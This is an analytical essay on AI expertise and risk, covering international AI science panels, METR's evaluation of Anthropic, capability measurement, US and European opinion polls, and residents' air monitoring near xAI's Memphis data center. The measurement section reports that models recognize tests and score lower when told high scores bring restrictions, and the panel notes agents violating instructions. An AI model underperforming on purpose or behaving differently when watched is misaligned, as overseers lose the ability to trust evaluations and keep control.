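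The panel writes more bluntly about control of AI than Bengio's other team does. Its members write that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking". They add that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of agents violating them is accumulating. Their executive summary mentions "catastrophic outcomes" but not extinction, and it gives no probability. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimates of the risk of extinction lie at opposite extremes, could both accept that there are no guarantees, because this is compatible with a tiny danger or an enormous one.

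The panel handles conflicting evidence on jobs differently. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 percent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The members take this contrast as evidence that "the same technology can produce different outcomes in different institutional environments". Institutions may explain the contrast, since Danish and American labor markets differ a great deal, but the panel has not shown that they do. The American figure covers only the youngest workers in certain occupations, and studies done at different times with different methods can also produce different results.

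Bengio was more cautious with reporters. He said that studies of jobs take a year or two and are out of date when they appear, and that economists disagree mostly because they imagine different futures for AI. Specialists can therefore agree about today's data and still disagree about what to prepare for.

### Keeping science apart from policy

Neither body makes policy recommendations. At the UN launch, a reporter asked why the panel had not called for an international organization to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicize the panel's work and damage its ability to supply evidence. He said that mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth, as had happened to some extent in the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. An AFP journalist objected that climate scientists had spent decades describing the problem without much result.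 Bengio replied that the UN had created a separate body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where states could decide what to do.

The separation has advantages. Ressa said it made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila alike. It also resembles Daniel Sarewitz's advice to argue about values openly and not through science. But the separation is incomplete. Ressa told the same reporters that the most urgent change in governance was to regulate the systems that spread posts instead of policing individual posts, and that the report was "very firm" on this. Both reports also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench bad rules and those that wait may act too late. How much harm to risk on either side is a question of values, and choosing which danger to stress already leans towards an answer. Brian Wynne had made the same complaint about officials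 in Cumbria.

The panel's findings cover seven fields, from the economy to child safety, according to the UN's page for the *Preliminary Report*. The members plan shorter briefs on fast-moving subjects and an annual report for the next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### Who can test the most advanced models

The panel's members admit that they rely largely on evidence produced by others. Companies design most of the safety tests of their own models, and government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share. Without the kind of independent testing that medicines and aircraft undergo, the members write, assurance "largely depends on developer goodwill". They also report that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the strongest models.

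AI companies sometimes give outside researchers access. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks from August 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw data on training and on unreleased models, and interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI use, also with great uncertainty.

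Readers could not check most of the evidence behind METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. The agreement let METR disclose the cuts and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Critics of the estimate have to trust METR, whereas critics of reactor safety in the 1970s could find weak assumptions by reading the official study closely.

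METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on them for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR's new rules would require a co-author in that position to withdraw. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Beck described scientists gathering around sponsors, but a company can also have some influence over an evaluator it doesn't pay, because it can decide whether to invite the evaluator back.

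Two weeks later, OpenAI published its own figures in *Research acceleration* (2026). It estimated that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On a measure similar to METR's, however, OpenAI found only a small increase in how fast its models improved, according to Mother Jones. The difference between the two companies' results may be real or may come from how they measured, and outsiders cannot tell which. OpenAI says the law should require companies to report such indicators, but this would help only if they had to measure the same things in the same way.

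### Why measurement is getting harder

Access alone would not solve the problem. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added in the title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's main measure is the "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In the 2026 tests it reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

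A test of this kind needs tasks that the best models still fail, and these are running out. METR (2026) had already warned in January that the newest models could not do only a few of its 228 tasks. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had estimated the human time for 26 of those without measuring it. It put the time horizon of one leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, with a plausible range of 170 to 729. Changing the collection of tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent. To measure longer tasks properly, evaluators have to pay skilled people to work on each one for days, while models improve within months.

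Even when time horizons are measured precisely, a steady doubling time can conceal uneven progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the time horizons of 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. An increase from 3 to 30 minutes therefore represents much less progress than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

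The tasks also tend to be ones that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Tasks like this show what models still lack, but people have to score them, which is slow and open to dispute. Bengio's report and the UN panel both say that some models recognize when they are being tested. Bengio's report also describes experiments in which models scored lower after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. A good result on a safety test may therefore mean either that the model is safe or that it noticed the test.

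### Repairing authority

The sociologist Gil Eyal, in *The Crisis of Expertise* (2019), argued that governments rely on experts more than ever while the public has grown more suspicious of them, and that each trend reinforces the other. Institutions try to win back trust by including more people in expert work, or by relying on objective procedures, such as randomized trials, that leave less to judgment. Eyal thought these remedies undermine each other and often deepen the crisis.

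Both AI bodies combine inclusion with objective procedure. They include nominees or members from dozens of countries, and they promise systematic review and no policy advice. Inclusion lets the UN panel claim to speak for more than the rich countries, but it also explains why Ressa's "floor" is so low on the most disputed points. Objective procedure would require measurements that anyone could repeat, which companies withhold and evaluators struggle to make. Inclusion also covers only nationality and profession. Neither body gives a formal role to people who have lost work or suffered harm through AI, so their questions are considered only if an expert thinks of them.

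*Beyond Speaking Truth?*, by Kathrin Braun and Cordula Kropp (2010), introduced a group of studies on what institutions do when uncertainty undermines the idea that scientists simply tell officials the truth. The AI panels have responded by publishing the uncertainty, whereas scientific institutions used to discuss their doubts internally and present firm conclusions to the public. Bengio told reporters that he was "agnostic" about whether AI would soon accelerate its own development and that he had no crystal ball, an admission that a physicist defending a reactor license in 1975 would have hesitated to make.

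Scientists from rival states, and from both sides of the dispute over whether AI could cause human extinction, helped produce texts stating that nobody can yet guarantee control of advanced AI and that testing lags behind. They settled many differences in committee and then addressed governments together. This comes close to contradicting Beck's prediction that experts would split in public. Ressa said the differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the work.

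The panels' agreement did not restore a monopoly on expertise. Their strongest common finding is about what science cannot yet establish, and it leaves governments to decide how much danger to accept. Governments could also still choose among scientific bodies. The United States let the UN panel be created by consensus, then voted against appointing its members and withheld its support from the International AI Safety Report. It did not have to show that either was wrong about AI. A government that rejects these bodies still needs scientific advice on AI, but it can appoint its own scientists.

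## Opinion polls of the public and of AI experts

Neither of the international panels gives ordinary citizens a formal role, so governments learn what people think about AI mostly from opinion polls. Polls can also be used to test Beck's prediction that lay people will stop deferring to experts and ask questions that experts do not answer. Pollsters now question Americans about AI many times a year, and some have put the same questions to AI experts. The public is much more pessimistic than the experts, though both groups fear several of the same dangers. The public's greater pessimism may come from ignorance, as officials used to say of opposition to nuclear power, or from reasons that would remain however much people were taught about AI.

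### Pew's paired survey

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization, made the best-known comparison of public and expert opinion on AI in 2024. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports its surveys of 5,410 American adults, from 12 to 18 August, and 1,013 AI experts, from 14 August to 31 October. Pew recruits its panel of adults from randomly chosen home addresses and weights their answers to match the population.

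There is no complete list of AI experts, so the researchers collected the names of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024. To count as experts, people also had to live in the United States and confirm that their work concerned AI. The conferences covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research, so the experts include people who have never built an AI system.

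| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
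| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Worry more about too little government regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |

The public and AI experts disagreed most about whether AI will do any good. They had similar views on several harms that AI already causes, and about one in ten in each group expected AI to improve elections. More than half of each group wanted more control over how AI affects their own lives. Experts could expect AI to help the country and still think that it spreads falsehoods and that the government would do too little about it.

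Pew could not weight the experts' answers, because no reliable figures exist on who works in the field, so the answers represent only the people who replied. This matters because 63 percent of the male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36 percent of the female experts. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the experts who replied were men. If half had been women, the experts' total would have been about 50 percent instead of 56, and the gap with the public would have shrunk from 39 points to about 33. The overrepresentation of men therefore explains only a small part of the gap. Even the female experts were twice as likely as the public to expect a positive effect.

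### Comparisons outside the United States

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,100 Germans with 119 academic AI researchers, most of whom lived in Germany. Each participant rated 15 statements drawn at random from a list of 71, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". They judged how likely each development was within ten years, how risky it would be for them, how useful it would be, and how good or bad it would be overall. The study converted the answers to a scale from minus 100 to plus 100.

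The public rated the risks higher than the German experts did (35 against 19) and the benefits lower (−5 against 15). Both groups were negative overall, the public at −20 and the experts at −4. The experts thought most of the developments were more likely than the public did, including positive ones such as "AI will improve our health" and negative ones such as "AI will prefer certain groups of people". The public thought "AI will destroy humanity" and "AI can no longer be controlled by humans" were more likely than the experts did.

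A smaller, more recent and mostly European comparison, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), analyzed answers collected in 2025 from 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public. Among practitioners, 31 percent thought companies should be allowed to train AI on copyrighted work without the owner's consent, compared with only 4 percent of the public. The study recruited volunteers through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-sharing site, so its percentages do not represent any country's population.

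In 2024, a London team surveyed published AI researchers and found that their views on risks were close to the public's, which agrees with the lower part of Pew's table. The two surveys suggest that experts differ from lay people mainly in expecting more benefits, not in overlooking the harms.

No one seems to have repeated Pew's 2024 survey of AI experts. Pew's December 2026 newsletter, *How Americans followed the 2026 midterm results*, still uses the 2024 figures for experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes a 2025 expert panel whose median member thought that by 2040 AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century". This estimate is about the size of AI's effects and does not cover whether they will be good. Experts may have become more worried since 2024, as some AI company employees publicly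 did in September 2026, so the current gap between experts and the public is unknown.

### Where Americans stand in late 2026

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, compared five polls that used random samples. In all five, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. Roser excluded polls that anyone can sign up for because these can go badly wrong. One such poll suggested that 20 percent of young Americans considered the Holocaust a myth, while Pew's random sample put the figure at 3 percent.

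The size of the majority depends on the answers on offer. When Pew repeated its question in June 2026, 52 percent of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose "equally concerned and excited". The ratio of concerned to excited people has risen from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one. When Quinnipiac University asked Americans whether AI would do more good or more harm in their daily lives, 34 percent answered "more good", almost four times Pew's share of excited people.

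Quinnipiac, Reuters and CBS held polls in September, after AI models had hacked companies and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Eighty-six percent supported mandatory independent safety standards, even if they slowed development.

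Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos questioned 1,277 adults in the same month. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73 percent thought companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and that 55 percent considered a slowdown good and 13 percent considered it bad. Only 39 percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, and 11 percent thought it was having a positive one. The rest were unsure or gave no answer, so many people who want more caution are undecided about AI as a whole.

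CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that very few of the 2,051 adults polled by CBS and YouGov wanted to stop AI altogether, because most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and many hoped for medical discoveries. In the Reuters poll, 73 percent had said that safe development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries. These answers conflict less than they seem to, because Reuters made people choose between safety and staying ahead, whereas the people CBS questioned could want both.

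In October the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About four in ten trusted neither political party to handle the subject.

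The warnings from inside the AI companies appear to have changed general opinion very little. In Quinnipiac's polls, 55 percent of respondents expected more harm than good from AI in March, and 53 percent did in September. Reuters measured a rise in negative views from 36 to 39 percent between August and September, which is within its margin of error, although 69 percent of Americans had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Americans were pessimistic before the alarm became public. Fear of extinction may still have grown, since these questions were about AI in general.

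Reporters can also mistake a newly added survey question for a growing fear. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* discusses a survey by Chapman University in California, in which the fear that AI will harm the political process ranked third and the fear that it will hurt the economy ranked seventh. The presenter introduces AI as "climbing the ranks". But the researchers had asked specifically about AI for the first time that year, according to a Greek news report, Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, so there were no earlier AI rankings for comparison.

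### Why concern is not a probability

Quinnipiac's 73 percent cannot be compared directly with the 5 percent from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, because the 73 percent is a share of people and the 5 percent is how likely the median researcher thought a catastrophe was.

Suppose 100 people estimate the chance that AI will lead to human extinction. Twenty-five say zero, 20 say 2 percent, 20 say 5 percent, 20 say 10 percent and 15 say 50 percent, so the median is 5 percent. A pollster then asks the same people whether they are concerned. If everyone who sees at least a 1 percent chance says yes, 75 are concerned, almost exactly Quinnipiac's figure. With the same estimates, the number falls to 35 if people say yes only at 10 percent or more, and to 15 if they say yes only at 20 percent or more.

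People often worry about grave dangers even when they think them unlikely, just as a family insures a house that it does not expect to burn down. The finding that 73 percent of the public is concerned therefore does not show whether the public's estimates of the risk are higher than, lower than or the same as those of AI researchers. Many AI researchers would probably also say they were concerned if asked Quinnipiac's question, because a large share of those surveyed in 2023 put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent or more.

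The wording adds to the difference, because Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is easier to accept than a claim that it will destroy humanity. Roser writes that 73 percent "believe there is a risk", which is slightly different from what people agreed to. His wording is accurate if any chance above zero counts as a risk, but a reader may well think it means a large one.

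The 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority gives pollsters a question with fixed wording. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters in July 2023, 70 percent agreed with it. In 2024, about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. These answers don't show how likely respondents think extinction is, because someone who puts the risk at 1 percent can consistently agree.

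### Which experts the public exceeds

The German survey comes closest to a fair comparison because the public and the experts rated the same sentence, "AI will destroy humanity", on the same scale. The public thought it more likely. The experts were ordinary academic AI researchers, half of them with no more than five years' experience in the field. A different group, specialists in catastrophe, gave a median estimate of 25 percent in a February 2026 survey. None of the polls of the American public described here asked for a probability, so they can't show whether the public is more or less pessimistic than these specialists.

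The public is more worried than the typical AI researcher, but may not be more worried than the people who study how AI could cause a disaster. In Field's survey, experts who were familiar with AI safety ideas tended to worry more, so a lay person who worries more than the average researcher is not necessarily rejecting the relevant expertise. But worried people are also more likely to study AI safety, so these experts' agreement with the public is weak evidence that the public is right.

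Americans also resemble typical AI researchers in what they fear most. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. When the London team asked AI researchers for their greatest worry, malicious use was the most common answer.

### Whether ignorance explains the gap

Findings conflict on whether people who know more about AI worry less about it, as they would if worry came from ignorance. Brauner and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues (2024), who found that people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw more risk in AI, and Novozhilova and colleagues (2024), who found that technically competent people trusted AI more.

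*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, spoke for 13 minutes about why superintelligence could kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares wrote the paper together, so Soares helped measure the effect of his own talk. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

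Participants chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40 to 60 percent range to the 60 to 80 percent range. Kestin and Soares describe this as a rise from 50 to 70 percent, which makes the change look larger than it was. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of participants did not change their answer.

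Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it, and their mean rose by 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the mean rose by 3 points. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, but these numbers are too small to prove anything. People also became surer of their answers, especially the newcomers.

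Learning more did not reassure these newcomers. But Soares gave them reasons for alarm rather than a general education in AI, and a persuasive skeptic might have moved them the other way. Some may have raised their estimates because they felt the event called for it, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Kestin and Soares also had no comparison group that heard a different talk. The study is better evidence that newcomers' estimates are easy to change than that knowledge changes them in any particular direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, by contrast, experts with settled views had hardly changed them after eight weeks of argument.

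The public also isn't consistently more pessimistic than experts, as it would be if it simply feared what it did not understand. In Pew's paired survey, 62 percent of experts expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers within 20 years, compared with 33 percent of the public, so lay people may have worried too little about these jobs. Ignorance better explains why many people had no opinion, such as the third of the public who could not say whether AI would help or harm them.

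### Whether use reduces worry

Another explanation is that people fear AI until they get used to it. In the Chapman survey of 1,221 adults in April 2026, 46 percent of those who used AI at least once a week feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55 percent of those who never used it. But people may instead avoid AI because they already fear or distrust it. In February 2026, 76 percent of Americans who did not use chatbots told Pew that distrust of their accuracy was at least a minor reason for not using them.

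Changes over time give a better test of whether using chatbots reduces worry. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent. If use reduced the share of worried people by the full nine points in the Chapman survey, this 16-point rise would lower the national share by about one and a half points. The share of Americans more concerned than excited was 51 percent in August 2024 and 52 percent in June 2026, so any calming effect is too small to notice.

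Young adults are the strongest evidence against the explanation. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet worry has spread fastest among the young. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* shows that the share of people under 30 who are more concerned than excited rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2026, while the share who are more excited fell from 25 to 11 percent. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern has fallen from 59 percent in 2023 to 47 percent, so the two age groups have moved in opposite directions while the national total has stayed stable. Young people who use AI every week may worry because of what they see it do to their studies and job prospects, but these figures cannot show that.

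### Jobs, money and distrust

AI experts also have more to gain. Three-quarters of them expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public, while 43 percent of the public expected harm. Loakman and Lin suggest a conflict of interest over training data, since AI jobs often pay well and free access to other people's work helps researchers produce results faster. The public includes the writers and artists whose work is used for training. Even so, 64 percent of the practitioners opposed training on such work without consent, so most of them did not answer according to their own interests.

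People who think AI will take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other respects, according to the CBS poll. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night, and that his main worry was losing jobs, including his own. Worry about jobs may make people more pessimistic about AI in general, but people who dislike AI for other reasons may also be more likely to believe that it will destroy jobs.

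Self-interest leaves much of opinion about AI unexplained. In February 2026, 40 percent of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, but only 31 percent expected it to have a negative effect on themselves. The highest-ranked fears in the Chapman survey were about politics and the economy as a whole, and the fear of AI replacing people at work ranked lower. Male and female experts both earn their living from AI, yet they differed by 27 points on what it would do for the country.

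In November 2026, 33 percent of Americans were confident that technology leaders would act in the public's interest, a lower share than for any other group the poll asked about, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026). In the 2024 surveys, 59 percent of the public and 60 percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of experts at private companies.

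But distrust of the authorities can't account for the whole gap. When Pew asked whether the government would regulate AI effectively, 62 percent of the public and 53 percent of the experts had little or no confidence. That 9-point difference is too small to explain the 39-point difference in how many expected AI to do good. Trust also follows politics. Between 2024 and 2026, while the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share who doubted the government's ability rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans. These changes depended on who was in government and little on what people knew about AI.

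Fear of AI also varies by party, though less consistently. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats but 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". In the CBS poll, which YouGov conducted only days earlier, views did not closely follow party. In Pew's June survey, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited.

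### Whether the public weighs risks differently

Beck would have looked to values to explain why experts and lay people differ. According to Brauner and colleagues' review of earlier research on older technologies, such as nuclear waste and nanotechnology, moral judgments separated the two groups more than knowledge did.

They looked for the same difference in views of AI by calculating how much each group's overall opinion depended on the risks and benefits it saw. Benefits counted about three times as much as risks for experts and about twice as much for the public. This suggests that lay people give risks more weight, relative to benefits, than experts do.

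The published formulas can also show how much the public's greater sensitivity to risk matters. The public's verdict is roughly −4 − 0.36 × risk rating + 0.70 × benefit rating. With the public's own ratings (35 for risk and −5 for benefit), this gives about −20, the verdict they actually reached. With the experts' ratings (19 and 15), it gives about zero, slightly better than the experts' own −4. If lay people saw the same risks and benefits as the experts, they would therefore judge AI at least as favourably, despite their greater sensitivity to risk. Putting the public's ratings into the experts' formula also gives about −20, so experts who saw the same risks and benefits as the public would be just as negative.

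The different weights therefore explain almost none of the gap, which comes from what each group expects AI to do for people. Values can still shape these expectations. Someone who calls a machine's legal judgment useful is thinking of speed and cost, while someone who calls it useless may think that only a person has the right to judge another.

Americans apply such a standard when they judge which tasks AI may do. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that most accept some uses of AI in medicine, such as translating for patients, but want a person to review what it does. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with AI taking part in diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. They were least willing to let AI decide insurance claims. Better accuracy would answer some of their objections, but not that of a patient who wants someone to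 be answerable for a refused claim.

Such answers support Beck's idea of social rationality. A higher score on a medical test does not settle who will control the technology, who consented to the use of their work, or whether people will lose contact with one another. But the experts in Pew's survey also considered these questions, and they shared the public's wish for more control and stricter rules. AI experts are divided on these questions much as other citizens are, and they fit Beck's picture of the narrow technical specialist less well than the reactor engineers did.

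None of these surveys could separate the explanations properly. To do so, a researcher would have to ask each member of the public and each expert about their knowledge, use of AI, job, trust and values. On present evidence, different expectations of personal and social benefit explain more than ignorance or lack of practice with AI, and distrust makes people doubt that anyone will manage the dangers for them.

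### Trust in scientists

Beck's claim that the success of science had dethroned it implies that confidence in scientists should be falling generally, not just on AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ confidence in scientists* (2026) reports that 77 percent of Americans have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. The figure was 87 percent in April 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and fell to about its present level by the end of 2021. Americans still have more confidence in scientists than in business leaders or elected officials. The share with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists is 90 percent among Democrats and 65 percent among Republicans.

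The Wellcome Global Monitor, a survey of more than 140,000 adults for a health research foundation in London, covers other countries. Gale, in *Trust in science falls as Covid-era confidence fades, finds global survey*, reports that 77 percent of people had at least some trust in science in 2018, 80 percent in 2020 and 72 percent in 2025. *Situația financiară și încrederea în știință, o legătură neașteptată*, a Romanian news report by Mediafax, adds that these figures cover the 108 countries with comparable data, and that the share of people with little or no trust rose from 13 to 19 percent. Trust rose in Brazil from 64 percent in 2018 to 74 percent in 2025, but fell in Chile from 81 percent in 2020 to 63 percent. Salisbury (2026), in *Around the World, Trust in Science Is Falling*, calls the United States "a surprising outlier" from the decline.

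The fall of five points in seven years is too small to call a dethronement, and Wellcome's own representative denied that there was any general collapse. Beck thought that people lose their awe of science by watching experts contradict one another, which should affect those who follow such disputes closely. In the Wellcome survey, however, the share of people with a lot of trust in science fell most among those in financial difficulty, by 16 points since 2020 to 20 percent. Among those living comfortably, it fell by 10 points to 39 percent. Trust was also lower in more unequal countries and where people had less confidence in public institutions. This pattern fits Brian Wynne's explanation better than Beck's, because people seem to be judging how institutions have treated them.

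The surveys began too late to test the larger historical claim that people once deferred to scientists and then stopped. Pew has followed confidence in scientists closely only since 2016, and Wellcome's comparison starts in 2018, more than thirty years after *Risk Society*. If people had already stopped deferring by the 1980s, or had never deferred as much as Beck supposed, neither series would show it.

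High confidence in scientists is also compatible with Beck's narrower claim that people need science but still refuse to let it settle a question. Most Americans trust scientists, but most also want AI to slow down, while the AI experts Pew questioned were mostly hopeful about it. These findings can be reconciled, because the polls ask about scientists in general and the public may not see AI experts that way. Confidence in scientists is at 77 percent, and confidence in technology leaders is at 33 percent. An AI researcher employed by a technology company belongs to both groups, and Pew's figures do not show which group people have in mind when such a researcher tells them AI will be good for them.

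## Families and neighbours who gather their own evidence about AI

Some people have collected their own evidence about what AI does to them. They resemble the West German parents in *Risk Society* who disputed the legal limit for sulfur dioxide because their children had pseudo-croup. The limit was four times what the World Health Organization accepted. When officials used averages that hid the local peaks, the parents replied that their children were "not getting sick from the average value".

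Beck thought the parents needed such figures because their own testimony was dismissed as long as it conflicted with accepted science. He wrote that a farmer's cows might turn yellow beside a new chemical factory, but nobody would question the factory until scientists had proved the connection. Two disputes about AI test this claim. In Memphis, Tennessee, residents object to the gas turbines that power a data center. Elsewhere, users and families blame chatbots for delusions and deaths.

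### Counting turbines

In June 2024 the Memphis Chamber of Commerce announced that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would build the "world's largest supercomputer" in the city to train its chatbot, Grok. The site is a few miles from Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood that began as a community of freed slaves. Chow (2025) reports in *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* that the city's utility could at first supply only a third of the electricity xAI wanted, so the company brought in gas turbines.

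Neighbors noticed xAI's turbines in Memphis before officials said anything about them. In August 2024 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit that represents local groups, asked the county health department for the permits, and the department found none. The center's own chronology, *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, describes what followed. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. In April the center had the site photographed from the air and counted 35. When the mayor said that only 15 were running, the center sent up a thermal camera, which shows the heat a working turbine gives off, and found that 33 of the 35 were hot.

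The law center had an interest in finding violations, but a photograph of the site would have shown 35 turbines no matter who paid for the flight. Residents had contributed a local fact, much as the Cumbrian farmers did, and the lawyers needed an aircraft and a camera to document it, but not a theory of how the turbines affected people's lungs. Something similar happened in November 2025 across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where neighbors' complaints about noise were the first public sign that turbines were running to power xAI's second data center.

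### Two days of air samples

Counting turbines could not show what people were breathing. In June 2025 the city of Memphis hired a contractor, which sampled the air at three places for 10 to 13 hours on each of two days. The city called the results "definitive and reassuring" because they showed no dangerous levels of pollution.

Krystal Pollitt, who studies air pollution at Yale, told MLK50, a Memphis newsroom, that the wind had been blowing the wrong way to carry the turbines' exhaust to the sampler at a church near Boxtown. The contractor had also placed that sampler under a staircase, where air does not flow freely. A lawyer for an environmental group said the city had not measured ozone, a long-standing problem in the county. The city declined to comment on the wind.

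Neither critic mentioned that the samplers could not detect particle concentrations below 31 micrograms per cubic meter, or below 42 in one case. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets an annual limit of 9 for fine particles, which can travel deep into the lungs. Air with three times the permitted average would therefore have counted as clean.

Scientists at two public universities in Tennessee also studied the turbines, and their results sound contradictory. The Conversation's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens* describes the work done at the University of Memphis. Researchers there calculated how the emissions xAI had reported would spread, and found that fine particles would rise by about 1 percent. Satellite measurements showed no significant change in particles either. The calculation depends on the company's figures, as the full headline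 of The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality* states. The team also writes that a laboratory's two-day test in June 2025 confirmed its prediction for particles. If this was the city's test, as the dates suggest, the confirmation is weak because the samplers had detected no particles.

At TIME's request, researchers at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville used satellite data to study nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate asthma. According to Chow, average levels had risen by 3 percent since June 2024, while peak levels had risen by 79 percent right around the data center and 9 percent in Boxtown. The researchers attributed the increases to xAI's turbines and a nearby power plant that had been running more.

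Both teams may be right, since they measured different pollutants and turbines emit far more nitrogen oxides than particles. A resident who heard only "minimal changes" would get the opposite impression from one who heard only "79 percent." Beck had described this situation, in which findings answer different questions rather than contradict each other.

### The residents' own monitors

A campaign group, Memphis Community Against Pollution, then set aside $250,000 to study the air in its part of the city. It worked with a research organization, CEEJH, whose staff trained residents to use small sensors and interpret the data. From November 2025 to March 2026 the sensors recorded fine particles at three sites, one of them in Southaven. Stephenson (2026) reports in *Community air monitoring project finds South Memphis is regularly exposed* that the average at the worst site was above 15 micrograms.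 The city's samplers could not have detected that level.

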